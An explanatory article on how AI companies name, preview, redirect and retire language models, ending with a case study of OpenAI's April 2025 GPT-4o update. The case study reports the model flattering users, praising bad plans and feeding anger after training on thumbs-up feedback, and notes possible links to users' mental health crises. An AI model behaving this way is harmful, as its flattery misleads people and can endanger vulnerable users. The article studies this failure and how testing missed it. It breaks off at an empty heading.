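# Preview, experimental and rolling releases of AI models since 2023

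## What do version numbers, snapshots, aliases and preview labels mean?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their developers mostly run them on servers they control and sell access over the internet. App users pick a model from a menu or use whichever one the app offers. Software developers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and name a model in each request.

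For some years, companies released a numbered model and left it largely unchanged until the next one. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have increasingly released dated previews, experimental models and names that they switch to a different model from time to time. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" in a study or contract could now refer to any of several models, and the reader needs to know Google's naming rules to work out which.

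### What a user reaches through a name

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, such as how long its replies are and which requests it refuses. Post-training also changes the weights, so a developer can make several noticeably different models from the same initial training.

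The weights are only one part of the system that users interact with. In a chat app, the provider puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. In an API request, the customer usually writes those instructions. Safety filters, often separate models called classifiers, check inputs and outputs. Some products have a router, software that decides which of several models answers a request. Serving software runs the model and handles sampling, which means choosing each next piece of text partly at random, using the probabilities the model computes. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

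A version name fixes only part of the system that answers a request. Anthropic is the most explicit about which part. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the exact string that a request must contain. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. (Since the ID fixes the weights, the router presumably chooses between machines, not models, though Anthropic does not say so.) Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, but how much they matter depends on the user. A stricter classifier could go unnoticed in most offices and still stop a virologist's work.

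One such change came in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November list three models already in use (Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) whose text carries a watermark, a hidden signal that lets software identify the text as AI-generated. Anthropic announced no new IDs for these models.

A model's name also doesn't specify its reasoning effort, which the customer sets. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 describes effort levels that include `xhigh` and `max`, and a "pro mode" in which the model does more work before returning a single answer. All of these run under one model name, so a test score for "GPT-5.6" means little without the setting. Conversely, models with different names can have the same capabilities. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November 2026 and described their capabilities as the same,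 but only organisations that pass its verification programmes can use Mythos.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed state of a model that a provider serves under its own identifier. OpenAI tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model", and for GPT-5.5 it offers `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. The name `gpt-5.5` is an alias, which the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. An alias lets customers get improvements without changing their code, but a snapshot is better for those who need the model to stay the same.

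A model's ID doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic used to put a date in every snapshot's ID, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and kept `claude-sonnet-4-5` as the alias. In September 2025, the company wrote in its *Models overview* that it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in production, meaning in software that real users depend on. It dropped the dates with the Claude 4.6 generation. The ID `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like one of the old aliases but is a snapshot, and Anthropic now warns developers against the "common misconception" that it moves. In Google's cloud documentation, as of May 2026, the automatically updated alias `gemini-2.0-flash` points to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, while the alias `gemini-2.5-pro` points to a stable model also called `gemini-2.5-pro`.

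Version numbers carry even less information. Google's and Anthropic's naming schemes set the order of family, generation and size in a name, but not how large a change must be before the number goes up.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whichever "Instant" model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". The only snapshot listed for it is `chat-latest` itself, so a customer who preferred last month's behaviour has no dated version to go back to. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 for production instead.

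Names like this are a particular problem for researchers, because the model's behaviour can change after they publish their results. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an earlier name of the same kind, to avoid this. OpenAI later scheduled that name to shut down on 23 July 2026. The terminology is also confusing, since *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements, puts several `chat-latest` names under "model snapshots".

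### Experimental, preview and generally available

These labels describe how finished a provider considers a model and how much stability the provider is willing to offer. Developers offer experimental releases to gather feedback, with no promise that they will stay available or unchanged. A generally available (GA) model is one that its developer offers as ready for production; Google also calls such models "stable". A preview release falls between the two, and providers use the word "preview" in two senses.

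The label "preview" can mean that a model is open to the public before the developer calls it finished. Most of Google's previews are of this kind, and customers typically pay for them. The label can also mean that the developer offers the model only to selected users. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as an invitation-only research preview for defensive cybersecurity.

The label can also depend on who sells the model. Microsoft offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in its office software as a preview that administrators must switch on, and warns that it may update or remove previews without notice. Anthropic lists the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, in its own line-up without a preview label.

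Google's rules have become firmer. In October 2024 Google's *Experimental models* stated that the company could replace an experimental model with another "without prior notice". Its testing site, AI Studio, labelled these models "Preview", so the two words then meant much the same thing. In September 2025 Google's *Gemini models* still included that sentence, but it had a separate entry for previews, which it described as possibly unsuitable for production. By July 2026 Google had dropped the sentence from its model page. Previews now "may be used for production", and Google gives at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates one. Google still calls experimental models unstable and offers no notice period for them, so the change for those models is mostly in tone.

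Deprecation is the start of a model's withdrawal. OpenAI deprecates a model by announcing its withdrawal, and the model keeps working until a shutdown date. Anthropic calls a model deprecated when it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Both companies use "legacy" for an earlier stage, when a model gets no more updates but has no end date yet. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the company's minimum notice at 60 days, and recent retirements have stayed close to that. For example, Anthropic told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model on 30 November.

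| Provider | Kind of name | Notice the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Experimental | None stated |
| Google | Preview | At least 2 weeks before deprecation |
| Google | Alias ending in `latest` | 2 weeks, by email, before the model behind it changes |
| OpenAI | GA | At least 6 months before retirement |
| OpenAI | Specialised variant of a GA model | At least 3 months before retirement |
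| OpenAI | Preview | Possibly as little as 2 weeks before retirement |
| OpenAI | `chat-latest` | None stated for a change of snapshot |
| Anthropic | Publicly released model | At least 60 days before retirement |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or legal compliance requires it. Nearly every promise in the table is about models disappearing. Only Google's rule for `latest` names covers replacing the model behind a name that keeps working, and even that notice may be of limited use. Google's changelog for the Gemini API records the release of `gemini-3.5-flash` and the switch of `gemini-flash-latest` to that model in the same entry, dated 19 May 2026. An email two weeks earlier would have reached customers before they could try the new model.

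GA status doesn't guarantee that a name will keep referring to the same model either. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` as generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and announced in the same changelog entry that requests for it now went automatically to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google defines stable models as ones that "usually don't change", which leaves a little room for this. On Google's cloud platform, as at Anthropic, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead. A redirect avoids breaking the customer's software, as an error would, but the customer may not notice that the software now runs on a different model, which they may never have tested.

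### One name, three models

The history of `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` shows that a precise-looking name may not always refer to the same model. Google released a free experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. According to its changelog, Google added `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April as a public preview for paying customers. The date in the name makes it look like a snapshot by the usual conventions, so a developer who chose it could reasonably have expected to get the March model for as long as the name worked.

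The name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` pointed to its original model for 32 days. On 6 May Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, which improved coding and function calling (the model's ability to operate other software), and redirected the March name to it. Google released another preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05`, on 5 June and the stable `gemini-2.5-pro` on 17 June. On 26 June it redirected both the March and May names to the stable model. A customer who kept using the March name would therefore have used three models in 83 days without changing any code. In November Google announced that it would shut down the March name on 2 December.

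A silent update is a change behind an unchanged name that users do not hear about when it happens. Whether the May redirect counts as one depends on the user. API customers could read about it in the changelog that day, but 9to5Google (2025), a news site that covers Google, reported that the Gemini app did not signal the update. The app did change the label on the Gemini 2.5 models from experimental to preview that same week, but Google told the site that these were "just name changes".

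Under Anthropic's rules, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` refers to the same weights from its release until its retirement in November 2026, after which requests fail. The date in Google's model name identified only the version that the name first referred to.

### Model cards, safety frameworks and capability tests

A model card, or system card, is a developer's public document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It can also be unclear which model a card refers to. Developers can publish cards for previews as well as finished models. For example, Google announced the preview of Gemini Omni Flash, a video model, in its changelog for 30 June 2026 and directed readers to its card. Cards can also come late, as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

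A safety framework is a developer's standing, company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it runs the tests, and how it will respond to the results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which examine whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by exploiting flaws in computer systems or working out how to make a biological weapon. Testers run them on a particular snapshot or, before release, on a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during development that may differ from the version customers get. They also have to choose a reasoning effort and whether to leave the safety filters on. The result holds for that combination of model and settings. A test on `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April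 2025 measured the March model, but repeating it under the same name in July would have measured a different model.

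## How have release practices changed since 2023, and why?

Developers now keep models in service for less time than they did in 2023, and they more often replace the model behind a name that customers already use. OpenAI ran its first GPT-4 snapshot for three years. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as ready for production and replaced it after eight weeks. But the changes differ by company. Anthropic's newer models no longer use names whose underlying model can change, and Google has largely dropped the preview stage for its Flash models and now replaces them faster.

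### How long models served

The dates below come mostly from Google's changelog, OpenAI's *Changelog* and OpenAI's lists of retired models. Days served run from a model's release until its developer shut it down or redirected requests for it to another model. Dates marked "planned" were still in the future in mid-November 2026.

| Name | Label at release | Released | Replaced or shut down | Days served |
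|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` | Snapshot | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | Snapshot | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 1,228 |
| `gpt-4-1106-preview` | Preview | 6 Nov 2023 | 26 Mar or 23 Oct 2026 | 871 or 1,082 |
| `gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801` | Experimental | 1 Aug 2024 | 3 Sep 2024 | 33 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 891 |
| `o1-preview` | Preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | 319 |
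| `gpt-4.5-preview` | Preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 137 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | Preview | 4 Apr 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 32 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | Preview | 6 May 2025 | 26 Jun 2025 | 51 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Snapshot | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 491 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Snapshot | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 (planned) | 427 |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 |
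| `chat-latest` (first model) | Alias | 5 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 23 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | GA | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | GA | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 |

The table covers only a selection of prominent models, so it can't be used to calculate an average lifetime. But it shows that customers can't judge from the label how long a model will last. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a generally available model, lasted half as long as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. OpenAI's first GPT-4 Turbo preview lasted years longer than either. Dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic still remain available for more than a year, although OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot will have been available for less than half as long as its GPT-4 snapshots.

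The companies' records of these releases have flaws. OpenAI lists `gpt-4-1106-preview` under two shutdown dates, seven months apart. Google edits old changelog entries. Its changelog first listed the music model Lyria 3.5 as a public preview on 3 September 2026, but a later version of the same entry lists it as generally available. A current changelog label may therefore differ from the one customers saw on release day.

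### OpenAI's snapshots and movable names

OpenAI's chat API launched in March 2023 with a movable model name. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI told developers that `gpt-3.5-turbo` would always give them its recommended stable model. Those who wanted no changes could use `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301`, which OpenAI promised to support until at least 1 June.

OpenAI planned the first switch for April, but made it on 27 June. On the same day, 105 days after GPT-4's release, it moved `gpt-4` from the March snapshot to `gpt-4-0613`. Customers had two weeks' notice. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained that the new model had improved on most of the company's metrics but could be worse at some tasks, so some customers might prefer the older snapshot. OpenAI promised not to change a pinned snapshot in ways that would affect its outputs.

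OpenAI originally planned to shut down the March snapshots on 13 September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release. After feedback from customers, it extended support to at least June 2024, and it eventually kept `gpt-4-0314` running until March 2026.

OpenAI also kept the first GPT-4 Turbo preview running for about two years after the generally available version came out. It had launched the preview in November 2023 and planned a stable version "in the coming weeks", but that version arrived 155 days later, on 9 April 2024.

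By contrast, GPT-4.5 never moved past preview. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and announced 46 days later, the same day it launched GPT-4.1 in the API, that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5 after that withdrawal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* set its retirement from ChatGPT for 27 June 2026, nearly a year after API customers lost access.

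OpenAI made it routine to update the model in ChatGPT without changing its name. It announced six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, and withdrew the last after four days because the model had become overly agreeable. When it announced the first, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

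API customers could follow these updates through `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 as a "dynamic model". In March 2025 the company said it would bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks. But the newest dated GPT-4o chat model on OpenAI's retirement list is from November 2024, so customers who wanted a fixed version apparently never got the later improvements under the GPT-4o name.

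OpenAI's current movable name, `chat-latest`, continues this practice. The company introduced it on 5 May 2026 and had replaced the model behind it four times by mid-November, on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The intervals grew from 23 days to 62. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had also replaced the models behind two names that included a version number, `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` in February and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` in March, for a total of six replacements in about ten months.

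OpenAI also changed the meaning of `chat-latest`. Until June, OpenAI defined it as the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. In August the definition became the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October OpenAI added business and enterprise users. A developer who chose the name in May to get a quick conversational model may have ended up with a different kind. OpenAI's release notes describe the May update, which made answers easier to read and reduced bullet points, but have no entry for the June or August update.

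OpenAI still uses the 2023 arrangement for other products. It released new snapshots of several small audio models on 15 December 2025 and switched the general names to them on 13 January 2026. Customers had 29 days to try the new versions before the switch, and OpenAI listed the older snapshots for anyone who wanted to keep using them. The company can evidently offer a fixed alternative alongside a movable name, but it has chosen not to for `chat-latest`.

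Even customers on fixed snapshots may have to switch models sooner than they expected. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and it does not explain the difference there. It has also added image-generation models to the group that gets only three months' notice.

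### Google's experimental, preview and Flash models

Google moved fairly quickly from its early previews to finished models. It released Gemini 1.5 Pro as an API preview on 9 April 2024 and made it generally available 44 days later.

Google released its first experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1 August 2024 and a successor on 27 August. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Google would redirect requests for the older model to the new one from 3 September. Some users were already tired of the pace, and one wrote that they needed "a real upgrade", Gemini 2.0, instead. On 24 September Google released a stable model, `gemini-1.5-pro-002`, based on these experimental versions.

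Later experimental models were less certain to become generally available. In November 2024, Google released `gemini-exp-1114` and `gemini-exp-1121` a week apart, and neither name included a generation or size. Google released an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025 but never listed a generally available version. It released the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 days after the experimental 2.0 Pro and continued with that model instead.

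Google then mostly switched from the label "experimental" to "preview". The last new experimental models in its changelog date from 20 May 2025, when it was already releasing previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirecting their names to other models. The drop in experimental releases after that did not necessarily mean that customers were getting more stable models.

The clearest case is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google released on 18 November 2025 as the first model of a new generation. In January 2026 Google pointed `gemini-pro-latest` to it, so customers who asked for the latest Pro model got a preview. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February and a week later gave customers 11 days' notice that it would shut down the older preview. On 9 March, 111 days after the older model's release, Google withdrew it and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

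Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June 2025. Its next flagship language model to become generally available was Gemini 4 Argon, 483 days later, on 13 October 2026. Google never made Gemini 3 Pro generally available, and by mid-October 2026 it hadn't listed a generally available version of 3.1 Pro either. For much of the time between the two releases, customers who wanted a Pro model newer than 2.5 had to build on a preview or wait.

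In 2026, Google released four of the smaller Flash models as generally available without listing a preview first. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September, with the gaps shrinking from 63 days to 23 and then 20. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) contrasts these releases with the planned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to ship in June and still listed as "coming soon" in September.

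People cited by the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Shao summarises, said that Flash models need less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams can test different approaches at once. Google had also discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Flash was also commercially attractive because demand for the API was growing while Google was short of computing capacity.

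On 8 October, Google redirected requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6. It had advertised an introductory price for 3.7 Flash until 31 December, almost three months after the redirect.

The redirect could also raise a customer's bill. Google charged the same price per token (a small piece of text) for 3.7 and 3.8. But Shao reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that 3.8 cost about 40% more per task at a high reasoning setting. It wrote longer outputs and took more steps. The difference may be smaller for customers who use other settings or have simpler tasks.

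Google still uses previews. It released robotics models in preview in July 2026 and a new preview of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, in September. Some of its previews still reach general availability. The video model Gemini Omni Flash did so in 58 days and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 65. Google also doesn't replace every stable model quickly, and it was still serving Gemini 2.5 Pro to existing users in October 2026.

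Google's newest flagships have followed the same pattern as Flash. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available four weeks after Argon, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that copies developers' changelogs. Google had called Argon its "most capable model" and now called Carbon its "most capable reasoning model". Google uses the label "preview" less often than before but has continued to replace its models, so a count of previews would give the wrong idea of how stable they are.

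### Practices at other developers

Anthropic has moved from movable aliases to fixed IDs. Judging by the version numbers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it still releases new versions often, but customers have to change the ID in their software to use them. A company can therefore release models quickly without automatically switching its customers to them.

xAI, the developer of Grok, used a mixed system in 2025. A plain model name pointed to the latest stable version, the same name ending in `latest` pointed to the newest version, and a dated name stayed fixed.

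DeepSeek has used the same API name for successive models while also publishing their weights. It switched `deepseek-chat` to DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and to an updated V3 the following March. Customers who still wanted the December model could download it and run it themselves if they had the hardware.

Meta's Llama models are also downloadable, and a downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner replaces it. Meta has used point numbers for its newer Muse Spark line, which had reached version 1.3 by early September 2026. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, so stability depends partly on whether a model is hosted or downloaded, not only on which company made it.

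### Unfinished and restricted previews

The word "Preview" describes different kinds of release in Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Mythos Preview. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was unfinished, while Claude Mythos Preview is restricted because the abilities that help defenders find weaknesses in software could also help attackers.

Whether a model is finished and who may use it are separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

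| | Open to customers generally | Open to approved customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Called generally available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-Rosalind |
| Called a preview | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Mythos Preview |

Release labels can be confusing. In September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, "generally available", but only to approved organisations through a trusted-access programme. The label here means only that the product is ready.

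Developers also release some versions of a model family to the public and others only to approved users. When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to everyone, it offered a cybersecurity version through Fairwind, a controlled programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for most security work, while Daybreak Red requires separate approval and includes models trained to test whether an attack works.

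The two kinds of preview have nearly opposite effects on safety. An unfinished public preview exposes many people to a model before its developer is fully satisfied with it, while a restricted preview keeps most people from using a model that may be finished. Knowing that a company "released a preview" is of little use without knowing how many and what kind of people got access.

### Feedback, fixes and the cost of old models

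Developers give several practical reasons for releasing models early and replacing them often. The most common is feedback. In 2024 Google wrote that it released experimental models to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last is a marketing reason, which companies rarely include in technical documentation. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a way to learn about the model's strengths and limitations, including from uses it had not expected.

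Feedback does lead to changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT on 3 March 2026 and updated it thirteen days later to write fewer teasers, such as promises of things the reader would "never believe". Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved developers' complaints about the wordiness of 3.5. Both companies responded to complaints about style, but Google gave the result a new number and OpenAI kept the old name. The need for feedback can therefore explain why a company releases a new model, but not why it releases that model under an old name.

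Replacing a model under the same name is easier to justify when the model is faulty. In September 2026 OpenAI found that a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images had made them worse at visual tasks. It corrected the fault three days after release and kept the same model names. Most customers would want such a repair at once. OpenAI still advised customers who used images to rerun their tests, because even a repair can change results they depend on.

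A provider that controls the model can also reverse a bad update quickly, which would be much harder with millions of downloaded copies. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but the company's automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

Old models also cost money to keep, because a hosted model takes up expensive processors even when few people use it. In May 2026 OpenAI retired little-used models from ChatGPT, saying this would help it serve its newer ones better. In September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, citing the need for enough capacity. Logan Kilpatrick, Google's product lead for AI Studio, said the 2024 redirect was simply meant to avoid the confusion of having too many versions live at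 once.

Cost, more than technology, limits how long customers can keep using the same version of a model. In 2023 OpenAI offered large customers dedicated computing capacity on which they could keep a fixed version, and estimated that this could be economical above roughly 450 million tokens a day. In 2026 it still told customers that they might be able to buy capacity to keep a model after its shutdown date. This is probably too expensive for a university research group, though perhaps not for a large bank.

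### The argument for gradual release

Some developers also argue that frequent releases are good for society. In a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that developers should release increasingly powerful AI in steps. People and institutions would then have time to understand each system and adapt, and lawmakers would have time to write rules. Developers would also learn from real use about problems their own tests had missed. If a company instead worked in private for years and then released a far more powerful system, everyone would have to adjust at once.

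The argument is plausible and has some evidence behind it. Ordinary use reveals faults that developers miss, as the repairs and reversals above show. People also tend to understand a technology better after using it than after only reading about it.

However, frequent small releases help society adapt gradually only if people have time to respond to each one. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7, and a hospital or regulator could hardly have finished evaluating the first before the second arrived. People also need to know that a model has changed, which is less likely when a developer updates it without changing its name.

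The argument also doesn't require a developer to remove the previous model. A company could release each improvement as a new snapshot and keep the old one available for a year, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Developers remove models sooner mainly for reasons of cost and convenience, and they shouldn't use the argument about society to justify it.

A more serious reply is that some harms can't be undone after release. If an update makes a model too wordy, the developer can fix it the next week with little harm done. But if a model helps someone work out how to make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, withdrawing it doesn't take back the knowledge or undo the attack. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can't even withdraw the model, since copies remain on other people's machines.

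Altman accepted part of this. He wrote in his essay that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, for example if systems gave too much power to malicious people, and that OpenAI would then change its approach. It is hard to recognise such a shift early enough. Learning from use works best when small harms come before large ones and resemble them. A gradual rise in bad medical advice would give a developer some warning, but the first sign of a dangerous new ability in biology or hacking might be a disaster.

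A defender of gradual release can answer that developers should test for such abilities before release and begin with a small group of users. That is a good answer, but it changes the original proposal, in which the public gets each new model early and the developer learns from what happens. The developer would now have to know enough about the danger beforehand to decide who should get the model at all.

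Developers have adopted the revised version for some of their most hazardous models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI and Google limit specialised cybersecurity models to approved users while still updating general models for everyone. Restricted access preserves some of the benefit of gradual release, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities spread. But this approach depends on the developer spotting the danger in advance and on approved users keeping their access secure.

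## What testing does a routine model update get, and what can it miss?

OpenAI runs fewer tests on a routine update to a ChatGPT model than on a new flagship model. We know a good deal about those tests because they failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made and approved updates, and how it came to release this one.

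### How OpenAI makes and approves an update

Each update involves new post-training. The model first trains on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

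An update often contains many small changes. OpenAI tests them separately, combines them in one candidate model and then evaluates the candidate. As of May 2025, it used these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Which models | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | All | Evidence |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff | All | Evidence |
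| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | All | Could block a launch |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Invented facts, misleading behaviour | Not stated | Mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier-risk tests | Help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar harms | "Potentially frontier" models | Part of the safety evaluations |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Known harms and new risks | Frontier models and risky new products | Part of the safety evaluations |
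| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Candidates that looked like improvements | Evidence |

Offline evaluations test a model on prepared questions, without live users. An A/B test gives some users the updated model and compares their results with those of users on the current model.

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a release. They included questions about suicide and health but concentrated on people trying to misuse the model. An update that treated well-meaning users badly could therefore pass. OpenAI didn't say whether it ran the frontier-risk tests on the April update. It probably didn't run them, because it had called an August 2024 update to GPT-4o "not a new frontier-class model".

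### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. According to OpenAI's release notes, the January 2025 update made the model use more emojis, but the March update made it use fewer.

The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often by flattering people or agreeing with them instead of giving better answers.

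OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. Now suppose two changes each add 10 percentage points to feedback's share. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 6.8 to 6.2, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The real changes were more varied, and OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the signals.

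The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those on behaviour. It also did well with users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI A/B tested several candidates and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

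The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well because of that flattery.

OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and the company was researching related problems. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

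### The testers' warning

Some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the testers did identify the problem, adding a sycophancy test isn't enough, because OpenAI already had the relevant information and released the model anyway.

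In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argued that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI could hardly release any personality update if one tester's discomfort were enough to stop it, since every such update changes a model's tone. But the company could have delayed this release to find out what was bothering the testers, for example by describing terrible plans to the model and counting how many it praised.

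### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". In its release note, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but didn't mention the new reward signal.

Users complained almost immediately. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

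The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said users now had an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, released in late March and known internally as GG. OpenAI didn't restore an even older version because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

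OpenAI's release notes list no newer GPT-4o model before GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default on 7 August, so users may have experienced GG's milder sycophancy for another 100 days. The loudest complaints were about HH, but users probably had many more conversations with GG.

The harm either version did is harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases can't all be blamed on one update, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. But a model that validates whatever a user says could plausibly endanger someone who is becoming delusional, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

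### The o4-mini rollback

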